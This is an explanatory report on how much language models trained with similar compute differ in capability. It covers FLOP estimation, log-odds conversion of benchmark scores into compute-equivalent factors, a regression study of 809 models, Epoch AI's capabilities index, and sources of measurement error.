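# How much language models trained with similar compute differ in capability

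## What does it mean for two models with the same training compute to differ in capability?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. To train it, developers run a very large body of text through the network, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to improve later predictions. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

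More training compute generally yields a more capable model, but two models trained with the same number of operations can still differ widely in what they can do. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and capability in test scores, so saying how much they differ requires a way to relate scores to compute.

### Counting the compute

The usual estimate needs two numbers, the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

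C = 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

Olmo 3 32B is a good worked example because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published nearly everything about how it made the model. The model has 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training on 5.5 trillion, 100 billion and 100 billion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.7 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

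We can check this estimate against the hardware. The first stage used 512 H100 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35 days. An H100 can do at most close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. At that utilisation, the stage would have used 1.1 to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula's estimate for the same stage is at the bottom of this range, about where we would expect it, because the 44 days include time lost to crashes.

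The formula leaves out some of the computation that grows with the length of the training texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which is only slightly higher. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N should include only the active parameters.

Differences in how compute is counted can cause larger errors than the approximation itself. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula and gets 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) counts differently and lists 1.18 × 10²⁴, about three times as much. Someone who took one model's figure from each paper could easily match two models trained with different amounts of compute. Where a developer publishes neither N nor D, outsiders have to guess, and Epoch AI's least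 certain category of estimates allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction.

### Same compute, different scores

Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) announced a model that is the same size as its successor, Olmo 3, and shares most of its architecture. It was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, or about 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within roughly 5 per cent of Olmo 3's training compute.

Models can be compared on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3 and the older OLMo 2 on the same benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Olmo 3 scored 65.8 per cent and OLMo 2 scored 29.4. The scores were closer on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where Olmo 3 scored 49.7 and OLMo 2 scored 46.9. On MedQA, a set of medical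 exam questions, OLMo 2 was ahead, 62.2 to 53.8.

The capability gap between even this pair of models therefore depends on which test is used, or which tests are averaged. Averages are still informative. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks and found that one underlying factor accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in scores. The remaining fifth includes differences in programming ability.

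### Why researchers use log-odds

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with the same recipe, giving each model ten times the compute of the last. A recipe is everything about a training run except its size: the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the ratio of data to parameters, and any post-training after the main run. The models' test scores usually form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The smallest models can answer almost nothing, so extra compute barely raises the score. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute lets the model answer more questions. The largest models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores have little room to rise.

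Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat these as the ranges where a benchmark is too hard for the model, where the score rises roughly linearly, and where the benchmark is too easy. They join the three with a smooth curve. The middle is steeper when the questions are about equally hard, because a model then goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of compute. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the rise more gradual. The lowest score may be above zero, because a model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25 per cent, and faulty questions can keep the highest score below 100.

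Raw scores are a poor measure of how much models differ in capability. GPT-2 was substantially more capable than the first GPT, yet Ho and colleagues point out that both would score 0 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI warns that models with nearly identical scores can differ widely in ability when those scores are near the top or bottom of a benchmark's scale.

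Log-odds straighten the curve. If p is the score, the odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. When scores follow the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of compute, the log-odds follow a straight line:

log-odds = a + b·log₁₀(C)

Here a reflects how good the recipe is, and b, the scaling slope, is how much the log-odds rise for each tenfold increase in compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted lines of this kind to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models. They rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero, and controlled for each model's developer and release period. Their slope is 0.79, which means ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2.

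| Score | Log-odds | Score after ten times the compute (b = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 77% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 95% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.5% |

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and scores may not follow it exactly. But it fits the MMLU-Pro data well, and Mertens and colleagues got similar results with more flexible curves.

### Reading the gap up and across

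Now draw two such lines on one graph, for two recipes, with one line above the other. There are two ways to state the distance between them. Reading vertically, one holds compute fixed and takes the difference in score: with the same number of operations, one model gets 60 per cent and the other 50. Reading horizontally, one holds the score fixed and asks how many times more compute the weaker recipe would need to reach it. This second number is the compute-equivalent factor. (Other names for it are compute multiplier and compute-equivalent gain.)

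The vertical gap is what a researcher observes, and a little algebra turns it into the horizontal one. Let the weaker recipe follow a + b·log₁₀(C), and let the stronger model sit δ higher at the same compute C. The weaker recipe catches up at some larger amount of compute C′, where

a + b·log₁₀(C′) = a + δ + b·log₁₀(C)

The a's cancel, leaving log₁₀(C′/C) = δ/b, and so

C′/C = 10^(δ/b)

For the pair at 60 and 50 per cent, the log-odds are 0.41 and 0, so δ is 0.41. With b = 0.79, δ/b is about 0.52 and the factor is about 3.3. If both models were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the weaker recipe would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the stronger model.

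A ten-point gap does not always correspond to the same factor. Between 85 and 95 per cent, δ is 1.21 and the factor is 34. That factor is correct if the S-curve holds all the way up, but a few faulty questions could change it a great deal when scores are so close to the ceiling.

On MMLU-Pro, the two Ai2 models differ by a factor of about 1.4, with or without a correction for guessing. The HumanEval gap is much larger in log-odds, 1.53. Converting it to a factor requires HumanEval's own slope, b, because benchmarks differ a lot in steepness. Using the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79 would wrongly give a factor of 86. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its capabilities index, which places models on one general scale, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs to gain about 35 points on the scale for one benchmark and only about 13 for the other.

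Most models have no counterpart trained with the same compute, but two models can still be compared by how much compute each used to reach a similar score. Ai2 said that OLMo 2 32B performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B at a third of the training cost. Both have 32 billion parameters, and a table in *Scaling with Collapse* lists 6 trillion training tokens for OLMo 2 and 18 trillion for Qwen 2.5, so OLMo 2 used a third of the compute. In the same table, OLMo 2 averages 78.1 and Qwen 2.5 averages 77.4 on seven tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science. Reaching nearly the same score with a third of the compute makes OLMo 2's recipe about three times as efficient.

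Which recipe is more efficient depends on the benchmark, because MMLU-Pro gives the opposite result. Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 61.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 46.9 per cent for OLMo 2. At a slope of 0.79, that gap corresponds to five or six times the compute. Qwen 2.5 used only three times as much, so its recipe was about twice as efficient on this benchmark.

### When the lines are not parallel

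The formula uses a single b, so it assumes the two lines are parallel. If they are, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, and one factor describes the difference between the two recipes at any scale.

If the lines are not parallel, the factor depends on where it is measured. When the stronger recipe has the steeper line, its advantage grows with compute, so a comparison between small models understates the gap between large ones. When the weaker recipe has the steeper line, the lines eventually cross and the ranking reverses. Even at a single level of compute, the factor can be measured in two ways. The extra compute the weaker recipe needs to catch up is measured along its own line, while the compute the stronger recipe could have saved is measured along the stronger recipe's line. With slopes of 0.6 and 1.0, a δ of 0.41 is a factor of 4.8 along the line with slope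 0.6 and 2.6 along the line with slope 1.0.

Lines do diverge in practice. A newsletter post from Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate line to each of a dozen model families. The slopes for general ability ranged from 0.13 for Meta's early OPT models to 0.58 for its later CodeLlama. Some of that range may come from the flat lower end of the S-curve, because they built their measure of ability from benchmark scores, not log-odds, and the OPT models were weak. Mertens and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant change in slope over the two and a half years of models they studied.

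It seems safest to treat a compute-equivalent factor as a local measurement, reliable near the amount of compute used to train the models and less reliable the further one extrapolates from there. This limitation is tolerable when comparing models trained with roughly equal compute.

### From one pair to many models

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent factor of its recipe. In the 60-and-50 example, the stronger model used 10²⁴ FLOP but has an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the weaker recipe. The number would change with a different reference, so effective compute means little unless the reference is stated. Ruan and colleagues use Meta's Llama 2 family as the reference and report each model's ability as the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it.

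A compute-equivalent factor compares two models, or a model with a reference. The spread measures how much a whole population of models with roughly equal training compute differs in capability, and is stated as the compute-equivalent factor between two named points of the distribution. For example, one can calculate a factor for every model, rank the factors, and divide the 90th percentile by the 10th. The endpoints need to be named because the ratio of the very best to the very worst can grow but never shrink as more models enter the sample. Large ratios are often easier to read in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The 3.3 above is about half an order of magnitude, and a spread of 41, one of the estimates Mertens and colleagues report, is about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

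Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, and some AI companies' safety policies use training compute to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But if models trained with similar compute differ widely in capability, a model well below the compute threshold may be as capable as another well above it.

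## How wide is the spread when many models are compared?

The two Ai2 models differ by a factor of about 1.4 on MMLU-Pro, but one pair is not enough to tell how far apart models of similar compute usually are. To find out, researchers take a large collection of models, predict each model's score from its compute, and measure how widely the actual scores scatter around the predictions.

The largest study of this kind, by Mertens and colleagues, covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the models of ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. The study's several other headline factors compare different things.

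### The 809 models

Most of the scores come from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran the same tests on thousands of downloadable models. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a leaderboard that also covers proprietary models, run by TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Neither leaderboard lists the number of training tokens, so the researchers collected those figures by hand from developers' pages and papers. For 16 models they had to rely on a website's estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, but leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern.

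Many of the 809 models share a large training run with others. Only 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard's entries, because other people downloaded a base model, trained it a little further and submitted the result. Mertens and colleagues usually give such a model the same training compute as its base. Two descendants of one base model are then treated as having equal compute, and any difference in their scores counts as a difference in recipe.

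The study leaves out ten reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These models use extra computation when they answer, and the data do not record how much.

### Separating compute from everything else

Mertens and colleagues fit one equation to all the models:

log-odds of score = constant + b·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The first part is the straight line from the previous section, with slope b = 0.79. The period term raises or lowers the line for all models released in the same stretch of nine to twelve months. The line rises by the equivalent of 7.5 times more compute between the first period and the last. The developer term raises or lowers the line separately for each of ten companies or model groups: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. All other developers fall into three groups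 by the average compute of their models, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline.

The remainder is the difference between each model's score and the score predicted from its compute, release period and developer. It is positive if the model scores better than predicted. Any of the terms can be converted into a compute-equivalent factor in the usual way.

How well the equation fits is given by R², the share of the variation in log-odds that compute, period and developer account for together. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on four samples:

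| Sample | Models | Slope b | R² | Left to individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 0.526 | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.637 | 36% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.614 | 39% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.683 | 32% |

They then divided the explained part among the three causes. This is difficult because the causes are correlated. The big companies train the big models, and later models tend to be larger. The share attributed to compute therefore depends on whether it enters the calculation before or after the others. They used the Shapley method, which averages over every possible order.

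Compute, developer and period together account for 52.6 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. Compute accounts for 32 per cent, which leaves about 21 for developer and period. Among the major developers' models, compute accounts for 45 per cent, which leaves about 19 for developer and period. Mertens and colleagues think compute accounts for more of the variation in this sample because it excludes many small, often non-profit developers, whose models vary for idiosyncratic reasons.

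The paper's summary of findings puts the developer share at 14 to 18 per cent, but its results section gives 14 to 34 per cent across the four samples. The 34 must come from one of the two half-samples, because developer and period together account for only 19 or 21 per cent in the two main samples. The wider range is safer to quote. In both main samples, differences between individual models account for more of the variation than differences between developers.

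### What the factor of 41 compares

Mertens and colleagues got the factor of 41 by taking those individual remainders for the major developers' models and comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th. The group has 122 models, so about a dozen lie above the 90th percentile and about a dozen below the 10th. Since the equation has already removed the effects of compute, release period and developer, the factor describes how much models differ from what one would expect of their developer at that time.

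Among models with the same compute, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about 1.27 in log-odds. If the two scores were centred on 50 per cent after correcting for guessing, the model at the 10th percentile would score about 35 per cent and the one at the 90th about 65 per cent.

If the remainders followed a normal distribution, the gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude between the 10th and 90th percentiles would be 2.56 standard deviations. One standard deviation would then be about 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.3, and half of all pairs picked at random would differ by more than a factor of four. The normal distribution is only a convenient assumption that makes the estimate easier to compare with others that use different percentiles.

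The paper's abstract states that "a firm can train two models with more than 40x compute efficiency difference", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The percentiles come from pooling all ten developers' models, so the top and bottom models may well come from different developers. One developer's models could be much more alike than another's.

However, the factor of 41 is too low for comparing models from different companies, because it leaves out the differences between developers. If the variance shares above are accurate, including the variation due to developer and period would raise the standard deviation by about a fifth, to around 0.75 orders of magnitude, and the factor between the 10th and 90th percentiles to between 80 and 100. Errors in the scores and compute estimates have the opposite effect, making the estimated spread too high, because they are also counted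 as differences between models.

The conversion from scores to compute matters as much as any of this. The factor of 41 uses the slope for all 809 models, 0.79, but the slope is only 0.47 among the major developers' larger models and 1.10 among their smaller ones. The same gap of 1.27 in log-odds would be a factor of over 500 at the larger models' slope and about 15 at the smaller models' slope. A single factor for models of all sizes is therefore a rough summary. These two figures are not estimates of the spread among large and small models, though, because a separate analysis of each half would also have its own remainders.

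### Developers, and a harder test

The largest factor in the paper's discussion of developers, 61, compares a major developer with the baseline group of small ones, not with another leading company. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient as that group and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Their coefficients imply factors of about 61 for Nvidia, 23 for 01.AI, 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 7 for Qwen, 6 for Google and 5 for Meta.

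The two most distant of the ten, Nvidia and DeepSeek, differ by a factor of about 27, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are within a factor of 1.6 of one another. Parts of this ranking are uncertain. For OpenAI, the range within one standard error of the estimate runs from 1.4 to 79. We can't tell from the data which of the three was the most efficient, or even whether they were better than the small developers.

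The companies at the top of the list do not have the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether developers with smaller models tend to be more efficient. The estimate is in that direction, but it is too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Across 785 models, the factor between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the individual remainders rises from 41 to 186 (2.3 orders of magnitude). If we again assume a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 0.89 orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately worked on mathematics, which would widen the gap between those developers' models and others with the same compute.

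The spread may be much wider for a specialised skill than for general knowledge, although one mathematics benchmark is weak evidence about skills in general. MMLU-Pro mixes questions from many subjects, so a developer who concentrates on one of them gains only a little overall, whereas concentrating on a single skill can raise the whole score on a test of that skill. This possible difference in spread seems important when using compute to predict a particular ability.

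### Why compute still explains most of the frontier

Compute varies even more than recipes do, which is why Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute despite these large differences between recipes. A model at the 95th percentile of their sample used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, a difference of 3.1 orders of magnitude. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude would span 2.1 orders of magnitude between the same percentiles, or a factor of about 120.

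The frontier figure comes from a comparison of two models, the best of the first period and the best of the last. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent after the correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6. In log-odds, the rise is 2.5:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Release period | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

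(The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.) Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 performed weakly for its compute by OpenAI's standards, which more than cancelled the gains from better shared methods and a more efficient developer.

Compute contributes 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which the summary rounds to 80 to 90 per cent. These are shares of a single model's score, so they don't conflict with the 32 per cent, which is a share of the variation among all models.

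Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute at nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶. With Epoch's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which would still be by far the largest contribution, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient.

The balance is different below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 per cent with 10²³·¹ FLOP, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0 per cent with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute the reduction in compute about equally to Minitron's later release and to its developer.

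Neither result is very informative about how models trained with the same compute differ. Compute explains none of the difference between two such models, however well it explains the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Building the best model in the world takes a great deal of compute, but an estimate of a model's capability based only on its compute can still be off by an order of magnitude.

### A scale built from 38 benchmarks

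The MMLU-Pro study uses only one benchmark, stops in early 2025, and leaves out reasoning models, which have since become the norm among leading models. Ho and colleagues offer a second way to measure the spread, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Most models have taken only a few of the 38 tests, and two models may have none in common. But if model A and model B took one test, and model B and model C took another, B connects A with C. Ho and colleagues use these overlaps to place all models and benchmarks on one scale:

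score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. To fix the scale's zero point and unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

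GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The calculation doesn't use training compute, so Ho and colleagues could then measure how capability rises with compute. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes built by the same recipe. Capability rose by 0.18 for every unit of the natural logarithm of compute in the first Llama family, 0.20 in Llama 2 and 0.12 in Llama 3.1. The average is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

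These slopes differ by a factor of only 1.7, much less than the slopes of the families that Ruan and colleagues compared in 2024. The spread may be smaller because all three Llama families come from one company and because the scale handles very weak models better. Mertens and colleagues gave every developer the same slope, so part of a developer's apparently fixed advantage may hold only at certain sizes.

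### The ten best models

When Ho and colleagues published their results in November 2025, the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. With the average slope, this corresponds to a factor of

e^(0.2/0.168) ≈ 3.3

in compute. The shallowest of the three Llama slopes gives 5.3 and the steepest gives 2.7.

The factors of 3.3 and 41 measure different things. The ten models did not have equal compute. Their closeness means their effective compute was similar, which a company can achieve with either a better recipe or more chips. The spread is also narrower because a list of the best models leaves out much weaker ones.

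Models on such a list can differ widely in training efficiency, as OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 show. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute. Its capability was slightly higher, 2.65 against 2.51, which is equivalent to another factor of 2.3 in effective compute. Together, these differences make GPT-5's recipe more than ten times as efficient, though effective compute across the group differs by only about three times.

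The public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now covers another year of models. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 points, and ten times the compute corresponds to about 9 points at the average Llama slope.

Ten of the leading models in Epoch AI's figures from mid-2026 scored between 155 and 161, a range of about 6 points, or a factor of 4.7. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The four points between first and third correspond to a factor of 2.7. These conversions apply a slope from Llama models of 2023 and 2024 to much larger or very different models, so they are only rough estimates.

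Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI had changed the statistical method behind the index by then, so small differences between older and newer scores are hard to interpret. The highest score on Epoch AI's comparison page *Claude Opus 4.5* is 173. The page lists Claude Opus 4.5 itself at 152, compared with 149.6 in the mid-2026 figures.

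These comparisons don't show how efficient the newest recipes are, because Epoch AI lists no training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. The largest known training run in its data is still that of Grok 4, from July 2025, which it estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To compare recipes, we have to use older models for which both training compute and capability measurements are available.

### Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

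xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. Epoch AI gives them 139.1 and 141.8 points, with error ranges that overlap. Its compute estimates are 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Claude, a ratio of more than ten.

If we count the two models as equally capable, Claude's recipe was about 11 times as efficient. If we treat the 2.8-point difference as real, that roughly doubles to about 21 times. The models were released too close together for a year of general progress to explain the gap.

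Claude's compute is the least certain number here. Anthropic did not publish it, so Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If Grok 3's estimate is held fixed, Grok 3 could have used 3.5 to 32 times as much compute as Claude, which is a substantial difference even at the low end.

The tests also gave Claude an advantage that has little to do with its main training run. In some tests, Epoch AI let it use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, and it lists no such allowance for Grok 3. The result for GPT-4.5, another model without a reasoning mode released in the same ten days, is consistent with this. GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly the same as Grok 3, and scored 137.6, which is 1.5 points lower, so those two recipes differ by a factor of only about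 1.6.

### Nine models with nearly equal compute

Developers of open models often publish enough to make the compute estimates more reliable. The following models, all from 2025, lie between 4.0 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April | 4.1 | 130.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April | 4.8 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May | 4.0 | 142.0 |
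| Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking | July | 4.8 | 145.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | 4.9 | 140.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | September | 4.4 | 141.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | December | 4.4 | 143.8 |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 came out less than two months apart and were trained with almost exactly the same compute, yet their scores differ by 11.5 points. At the average Llama slope, that gap is equivalent to a difference in compute of about 18 times, and the three separate Llama slopes give factors from 11 to 56. Some of the gap arises because only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model.

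The six models from the second half of the year are much closer together, spanning 6.1 points, which is a factor of 4.6 or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Six models drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude would typically span about 1.6. This suggests that recipes vary much less among recent open models from strong developers than they did in the MMLU-Pro study.

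There are good reasons to expect this. All six are prominent releases from companies that had seen one another's published methods, while the 122 models behind the factor of 41 include many minor ones from a period of more than two years. Averaging over many benchmarks also evens out strengths and weaknesses that show up in a single test. The two 2026 models with compute estimates fit the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 with 9.7 × 10²⁴ in April. The extra compute should add about two points, so their recipes look almost equally efficient.

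However, six models are a small sample, and their scores are not exact. Epoch AI's error range for GLM-4.6 runs from 132.5 to 147.5, which is wider than the gap between any two of the six scores.

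## How much of the measured spread is real?

The method in the last section treats any variation that compute, release period and developer can't explain as a difference between models, including variation caused by mistakes. If a researcher records a model's compute as ten times its true value, the model looks ten times less efficient than it is. Random errors like this widen the measured spread, but other errors narrow it, and two of the most important errors could do either.

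### Errors in the compute estimates

Most of the 809 models in the MMLU-Pro study have published parameter and token counts, so their compute estimates should be fairly accurate. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about ten times the 3.8 × 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's database and about 60 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in an earlier Epoch AI list.

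The compute figure in the MMLU-Pro study is probably several times too high, and perhaps ten times. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the usual 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to roughly 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An error of this size can change whether a model appears more or less efficient than expected. With the study's own coefficients and compute figure, GPT-4.5 gets about a quarter as much out of its compute as expected from OpenAI at that time. If we change the compute figure to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keep the rest of the regression the same, it gets about 2.6 times as much as expected.

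The study took its guesses for 16 models from a table by Alan D. Thompson, who infers the sizes of closed models from their capabilities, their developers' hardware and public statements. Some of these guesses are good. For example, Thompson put Grok 3 at about 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, and xAI's chief executive gave the same number that November.

Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models can contain a different error. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what 6 × N × D gives for all 671 billion of its parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, so the right figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 18 times less. This probably helps explain why DeepSeek came out as the least efficient of the ten major developers. The error makes an efficient recipe look inefficient, so the measured spread may be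 too narrow.

One problem with Epoch AI's earlier list always narrows the measured spread. Where developers had published too little, Epoch AI estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models had needed to score as well. This is a sensible way to find large training runs, but it is circular when used to measure efficiency. A model with an unusually good training recipe gets a compute estimate that is too high, so its efficiency looks ordinary.

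Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. These errors are useful here because they largely reflect differences in recipe. The seven errors that Epoch AI lists have a typical size of 0.36 orders of magnitude. If they followed a normal distribution, a factor of about 8 would separate the 10th and 90th percentiles. However, seven is a very small sample, and four of the errors are for models in the Llama 3 family.

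Fine-tuned models are assigned their base model's token count, which omits the tokens used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually adds few tokens, and where Mertens and colleagues had both counts, including the extra tokens made little difference to their results. A wrong count for a base model is a larger risk, because the error carries over to every model fine-tuned from it, and those models then look like several independent examples of a good or bad recipe.

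The measured spread also depends on what counts as training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used for a larger model that generated its training data. Estimates usually leave it out, which makes such small models look more efficient and widens the spread.

If all 16 models with guessed sizes were among the 122 from major developers, and the guesses were typically off by a factor of four, removing that error would lower the standard deviation from 0.63 to 0.59 orders of magnitude, and the factor of 41 to about 33. The mistakes about mixture-of-experts models could change the spread further, in either direction. Errors in the compute estimates also affect the slope, which they can distort more than the spread.

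### A small change in slope, a large change in the factor

The slope sits inside an exponent when we convert scores into compute, so the gap of 1.27 in log-odds behind the factor of 41 gives very different factors at different slopes:

| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope | Factor for a gap of 1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Major developers, smaller half | 1.096 | 14.5 |
| Major developers, all | 0.885 | 27 |
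| All 809 models | 0.789 | 41 |
| Major developers, larger half | 0.467 | 530 |

The difference in scores is the same in every row. Even the slope for the full sample is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.19. Changing that slope by one standard error in either direction gives a factor of 20 or 135.

The slope for large models is probably too shallow. Random errors in the compute estimates flatten a fitted line, because they spread the points out sideways without changing their scores. If the errors vary as much as compute itself does, the fitted slope will be half as steep as it should be. Halving the slope squares the factor, so a true factor of 20 would look like 400. The larger half of the sample probably contains most of the guessed sizes, and it includes DeepSeek V3. The factor of 530 is therefore not good evidence that large models differ more than small ones.

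The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built has the same weakness. A half-unit gap corresponds to a 12-, 16- or 64-fold difference in compute, depending on which of the three Llama families is used to estimate the slope. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the shallowest slope, from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Small gaps can be converted to compute much more safely than large ones. A gap of 0.1 units corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute at the steepest of these slopes and 2.3 at the shallowest. When a study reports a very large factor, it is usually sensible to conclude only that the gap is large, because its size in compute is so uncertain.

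### Practice for the test

Language models that know equally much can score differently if one has had more training on the test format, just as a student who has practised multiple-choice exams may beat an equally knowledgeable student who has never seen one. From late 2023, developers began to mention in their technical reports that they had added instructions or question-and-answer text to the main training run, or had chosen training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

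*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect in 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, by comparing those from before November 2023 with those from after. At the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

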